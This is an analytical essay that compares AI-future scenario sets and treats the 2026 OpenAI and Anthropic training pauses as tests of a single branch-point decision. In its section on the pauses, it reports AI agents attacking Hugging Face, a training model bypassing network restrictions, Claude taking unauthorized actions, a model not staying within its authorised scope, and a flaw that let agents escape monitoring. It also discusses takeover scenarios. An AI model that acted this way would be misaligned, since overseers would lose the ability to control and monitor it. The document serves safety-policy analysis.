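The first set, from 2023, started with five uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which makes 32 combinations. The officials removed the implausible or incoherent ones, and experts voted for five of the remaining 13. The 2026 edition rates six uncertainties (capability, access, security, adoption, jobs and international cooperation) from one to five, and publishes five of the 15,625 possible combinations (5⁶).

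The empty cell in the table is the most important gap for anyone worried about superintelligence. In this set, very fast progress always comes with misaligned systems and a race, whereas slower progress can go relatively well or badly. An official who tested a policy against the five scenarios would not learn whether it worked when progress was very fast and AIs did what their developers intended. *AI 2027* also leaves this possibility out of its race ending.

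The British scenarios are better at separating a government's choices from the conditions it faces. They assume no intervention by the UK government, so ministers can test any policy they are considering against each one. The IPCC's 2000 emission scenarios left out new climate policies, with a similar effect. Leaving out the government's own policy works best for a country that can't do much to alter the global rate of AI progress. The British scenarios would be less useful to the US government, because some of what they describe, such as the race in Take-Off, depends on American policy.

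"Slow" also means different things in these sets. Progress slows in Slow Burn and "Plateau" because the technology gets harder to improve, while in *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* people slow it down on purpose. A technical slowdown affects every country, so none has to worry that a rival will carry on at full speed. A government that tested its policies only against Slow Burn would be unprepared for a slowdown it had to negotiate and enforce.

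The Government Office for Science says that estimating each scenario's likelihood is outside the scope of its work, but its findings include several forecasts. One is that commercial and security pressures will drive rapid adoption "in most futures". If "futures" refers to its own five scenarios, "most" could mean three of them, which is the kind of counting the IPCC warned against.

### Eight worlds from three questions

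Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman produced a set with a more regular structure. Observatorio Global UDLAP traces their essay to the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, which published it in 2026. In the repost, Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, they ask three questions:

- Will AI progress accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time?
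- Will breakthroughs be easy or hard to copy?
- Is China really racing to build the most advanced AI, or is it spending its money elsewhere because it expects to copy others later?

Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds. For the US government, which has to choose a strategy, the answers are mostly states, so the eight worlds are like the rain and no-rain columns in the umbrella example. Sullivan and Feldman want policymakers to use the world they consider most likely as a base case, then test their policies against more dangerous worlds.

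A grid covers only the questions used to build it, and none of these three is about alignment. Both endings of *AI 2027* therefore belong in the same cell, even though humans keep control in one and go extinct in the other. In both, progress leads to superintelligence, China races, and breakthroughs are equally easy or hard to copy because the technology is the same. Adding a question about alignment would separate the endings, but it would also double the number of worlds from eight to 16.

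The cells are also unlikely to be equally probable. China might mistakenly hold back because it expects to copy breakthroughs that turn out to be hard to copy, but this should be less common than holding back when copying is easy. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that copying is easy, and that China holds back 70 percent of the time when it is easy and 20 percent of the time when it is hard. The table gives the resulting chances, with a guess at what would happen if the United States slowed down alone.

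| | China waits to copy | China races |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to copy | 35%: China slows too, because there is less to copy | 15%: China catches up, but America can copy its advances in turn |
| Hard to copy | 10%: America keeps most of its lead | 40%: China may gain a lead that America can't recover |

The dangerous case has a 40 percent chance here, compared with 25 percent if all four cells were equally likely.

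This table combines one of the plans with some of the worlds, which none of the sets does by itself, and it helps show the source of a disagreement about what America should do first. Since publishing *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo has come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies before asking China to do the same. He thinks China would then take the request more seriously, and that the policy would bring some safety even before any deal. He expects America to give up little by going first, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. In effect, he puts most of the probability in the top row. Someone who puts it in the lower right-hand cell has good reason to want a deal with China before America slows down.

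### The sets compared

| Set | Paths | How the authors arrived at them | Are acts separate from states? | What readers learn about likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | 2 endings | One vote that goes two ways | No, the vote changes but the difficulty of alignment doesn't | The authors find the race ending more plausible |
| *AI 2040* | 5 plans | Different American policies, mainly towards China | Partly, with American policy as the act | 5–20% for something like Plan A, then about 15% for catastrophe |
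| Greenblatt's scale | 4 plans | Political will and time for safety work | Partly, since governments can create political will | More time requires more political will |
| Centre for Future Generations | 10 endings | Nine yes-or-no questions, then judgment | No, treaties and technical facts are mixed together | The team doesn't offer them as predictions |
| Government Office for Science | 5 scenarios | Six uncertainties, then judgment | Yes, for the UK government | Outside the scope |
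| Sullivan and Feldman | 8 worlds | Three questions with two answers each | Mostly, for the US government | Policymakers should choose a base case |

Having more paths doesn't make a scenario set better at showing what a decision is worth. The Centre for Future Generations set has the most endings, but someone deciding whether to slow down would learn more from Greenblatt's four plans. The British scenarios are more useful than *AI 2040* to a country that has to cope with whatever happens elsewhere.

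### What happens to long lists

Mowshowitz expects that most people who discuss Plan A will never read it and will reduce it to a few points: slow down AI, make a deal with China, monitor computing power, threaten to destroy it if the deal fails, and expect everything to move very fast anyway. His list omits the other four plans, the chances of failure, and research transparency. Yet Kokotajlo pushed for transparency more than his co-authors did, and the tabletop exercises suggest that a slowdown without it could be wasted. In public discussion, *AI 2040* may end up as the claim that governments should slow down AI, which is roughly what many people took from the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

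A shorter story would not have answered the objections of people who read closely. But the authors gave most of their attention to one plan, Plan A. One author explained in the online discussion that the stories for the other plans were less detailed and ended ambiguously. One summary of Plan A, by SmarterX, is titled *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*, which gives an idea of the difference in scale. Readers might prefer Plan A to Plan S because they can picture how it ends, yet an author said in the same discussion that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

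A list of five plans can also look complete. Kokotajlo says there were too many possible deals to fit into one flowchart, and readers soon named options the team had left out. One suggested that the US government might take over the AI companies, as it largely does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Someone who had worked on *AI 2040* preferred to severely restrict the supply of chips while letting algorithms improve, which they thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another reader wanted researchers to stop publishing their discoveries, the opposite of what Plan A requires. Kokotajlo's team could add all of these, but each would make the list harder to remember.

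A short series of questions may be easier to remember than a list of plans, and the Mont Fleur team used one to connect its four stories. For Plan A, three questions would cover the main ways to fail. The first is whether the United States and China make a deal that each can check. If they don't, the race continues. The second is whether the deal lasts long enough. If it collapses, the race restarts, probably with more chips. The third is whether researchers solve alignment before regulators approve something dangerous. If the deal lasts but the dangerous approval comes first, AI takes over during a slowdown that had seemed to be working.

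## The training pauses of 2026 as a test of the single decision

In *AI 2040*, a newly elected president chooses among five plans for AI. Companies were already making smaller choices like this in 2026. Between July and December, OpenAI and Anthropic made five decisions to stop or hold back part of their work, while President Trump said he would not slow the industry down. If choices between speed and caution are made in a single vote, something like that vote should appear in these months.

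Companies train a model in stages. In pretraining it learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning (RL) it attempts tasks and gets rewards for success.

| When (2026) | Who decided | What stopped | How long | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August | OpenAI | RL on its latest models meant for release; its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run restarted on 28 August | Smaller runs, evaluations, products |
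| Summer, disclosed 31 August | Anthropic | Riskier training environments, outside cyber evaluations, new product features | Several weeks | Other model development |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive | Nothing; he called for slower progress | Open-ended | Training |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Tests of its own defences |
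| 25 September | US and Chinese governments | Nothing; they agreed to talk | Open-ended | Development in both countries |
| 26 September | Trump | Nothing; he refused to slow AI | Repeated on 29 September | Everything |
| 28 September (reported) | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still on hold on 18 November | Access to other Astra models |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies | Nothing; they promised controls and audits | Open-ended, voluntary | Everything |
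| 30 November (announced) | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Two new models came out in November |

### The summer pauses

OpenAI's summer pause followed an attack by its test agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes several pauses of different scope. The company first halted its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume. It paused RL for two weeks, but only for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI delayed its largest planned RL run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

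Smaller runs, other research and product work continued, Fortune (2026) reported. Some work on Astra, a new model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, met the new security rules and went ahead while other work on the model waited. Agence France-Presse reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* that the company began giving selected customers access on September 3, six days after the large run restarted.

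OpenAI also gave its staff a standing rule for stopping work. If the monitoring system raises a top-priority alert and the teams on call can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. Such a pause could happen at any time without a committee decision.

Anthropic disclosed on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet its own security criteria, so teams could presumably return to normal work at different times.

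Both companies reacted to something that had already gone wrong. A later Fortune report (2026) quotes Roon, a pseudonymous commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, asking companies to act "proactively" next time.

### A wider stop that lasted 11 days

OpenAI's September pause is the closest thing in 2026 to a decision to stop. On 20 September a model in training found a way around the company's network restrictions. OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported that month in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. (Inference means running a model that already exists.)

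OpenAI said it resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those 22 days, anyone relying on the company's public statements had reason to think the pause was still in effect.

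OpenAI used some of its strongest models during the pause. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a company statement that teams of agents, powered by OpenAI's most cyber-capable models, searched the company's research environments for weaknesses.

OpenAI also kept one of the restrictions that came out of the pause when it restarted training. Models no longer get live internet access while they train, and Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company hasn't explained what improvements would justify restoring it.

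Whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate decision. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Training resumed three days later, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, still gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company is holding back. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to make other Astra models available to more developers and businesses, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

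### Different answers to three proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had by then called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He argued that pausing made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

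1. Each company gives outside evaluators access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic could take the first step alone, and it did.

The US government answered all three within a few weeks, each differently. On 25 September it announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue with China, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. This was a small part of the third step. The next day Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' September report *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*. That was in effect a refusal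 of the second step. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' September report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. That is close to the first step, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

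None of these decisions stopped a training run, but the first step had some results. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match Anthropic's offer, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four independent assessors. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post in his newsletter, thezvi, but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented them as its way of carrying out the accord, which calls for less.

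### Anthropic delays a model before anything goes wrong

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no particular incident had caused the delay and that it would last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. This is roughly what Roon had asked for. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 staff were to move to safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei called such voluntary measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

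Earlier the same month, Anthropic had released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). Google apparently didn't slow down either. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source that mostly reposts other coverage, counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

The delay should also be compared with Anthropic's pace of progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had reviewed the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic lost six full weeks of progress in a year, it would still advance 2 × 46/52, or 1.77, times as fast as before. It would have to lose 26 weeks to fall back to the earlier rate. Six weeks also overstates the loss, because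 only pretraining stopped.

### Racing, slowing down or something else

A defender of the two endings could say that all of this was racing. The pauses resemble the chief executive's compromise in *AI 2027*, which OpenBrain more or less carries out in the race ending. Their small size also supports this reading. OpenAI stopped RL on its latest models for roughly three and a half of the about 20 weeks from mid-July to the end of November, and each pause of 2026 falls into the lowest category on Greenblatt's scale.

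OpenAI's actions during its September pause look more like the slowdown ending. It cut its models off from the outside, looked hard for weaknesses and changed the conditions under which they could train. In the race ending, OpenBrain does only a little retraining. Classifying 2026 as "race" or "slowdown" requires deciding how much slowing counts, and the answer could differ for training, releases and staffing.

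The companies reject both labels. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but immediately adds that the industry must slow down. OpenAI, quoted in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, says it wants competition "rather than a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner". These descriptions are convenient for companies that want to keep releasing models, but they are also fairly accurate about what the companies did.

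There may be more decisions of this kind in future. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. By November OpenAI also required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. A later review may catch a mistake made in an earlier one. But frequent reviews also create more chances to approve something dangerous, so a company could reach a terrible result without any single decision feeling momentous. If each review had an independent 2 percent chance of a disastrous approval (an invented figure), 20 reviews would carry a 33 percent chance of at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰).

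Small decisions are also easy to hide from rivals. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained it had paused without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. The complaint is fair, but OpenAI took three weeks to announce that it had resumed, so its rivals could have said the same of it.

### Why a sharper choice may still come

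The best reply on behalf of *AI 2027* is that nothing in 2026 tested its fork, because real AI systems were still weaker than the scenario's Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents succeeded at 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. Those rates had roughly doubled or more since March, but humans were still central to the work. A company whose AI fails most half-day tasks can stop it, examine it and start again, and can reverse its decision the following week.

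The committee in the story can't count on being able to reverse its choice once Agent-5 controls what its members know. Many reversible choices can therefore come before one that is very hard to reverse, and the pauses of 2026 are weak evidence about that last kind. Amodei expects the gap between the two situations to close quickly. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet.

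The pauses also risked less than the one in the story, where the committee fears that pausing would hand China control over the future. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day he announced the delay. Shares can rise for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster. A company that had to give up its whole lead might have no options left between stopping and carrying on.

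This reply is convincing about the vote, but less so about the months before it. People facing a sharp choice will depend on monitoring and outside access that earlier, more routine decisions put in place. In October METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions at OpenAI from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, although the evaluators hadn't verified this. If nobody had looked for such flaws, a future committee might have relied on incomplete logs when it voted, or seen no reason to meet.

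### What would count as a branch point

A branch point in the sense of *AI 2027* should meet three conditions. An identifiable group can choose between at least two courses at a particular time, the choice greatly changes the chance that humans keep control, and the group has little prospect of undoing it later. OpenAI's September pause meets the first condition but not the last, since the company ended it within two weeks and could start another. Trump or Congress can also reverse his refusal to use the brakes.

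A clear case would be a company deciding whether to let a model build its successor without human involvement when it has evidence that the model is misaligned. Amodei says AI can't yet build its successor this way but may be able to soon. He wants a law that would keep a much more capable new model out of frontier research, except for safety work, for 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Such a law would bring reality closer to the story, because somebody would have to say yes or no on a known date. Brivael Le Pogam, a startup founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that the regulator would then become the single point of failure.

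OpenAI's proposal of the same day could create similar moments. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each capability threshold, and the first would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Mowshowitz points out on thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little by this measure, despite being released almost three years apart, because most of the progress between them came after pretraining. A threshold based on perplexity alone could therefore fail to flag a much more capable model.

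A law against superintelligence would be a different kind of branch point because Congress would vote on it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Congress could later repeal it, so the law would matter only if it kept companies from building such a system in the meantime.

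The decision could also come without anyone recognising it. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it couldn't build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would reach that conclusion. Anthropic's next scheduled choice is in January, when it will either begin pretraining or extend the delay. Extending it by a few weeks would be another pause like those of 2026. If Anthropic instead found a problem it couldn't fix, and had to choose between abandoning the model and using it to build the next one, it would be in much the same position as OpenBrain's committee.
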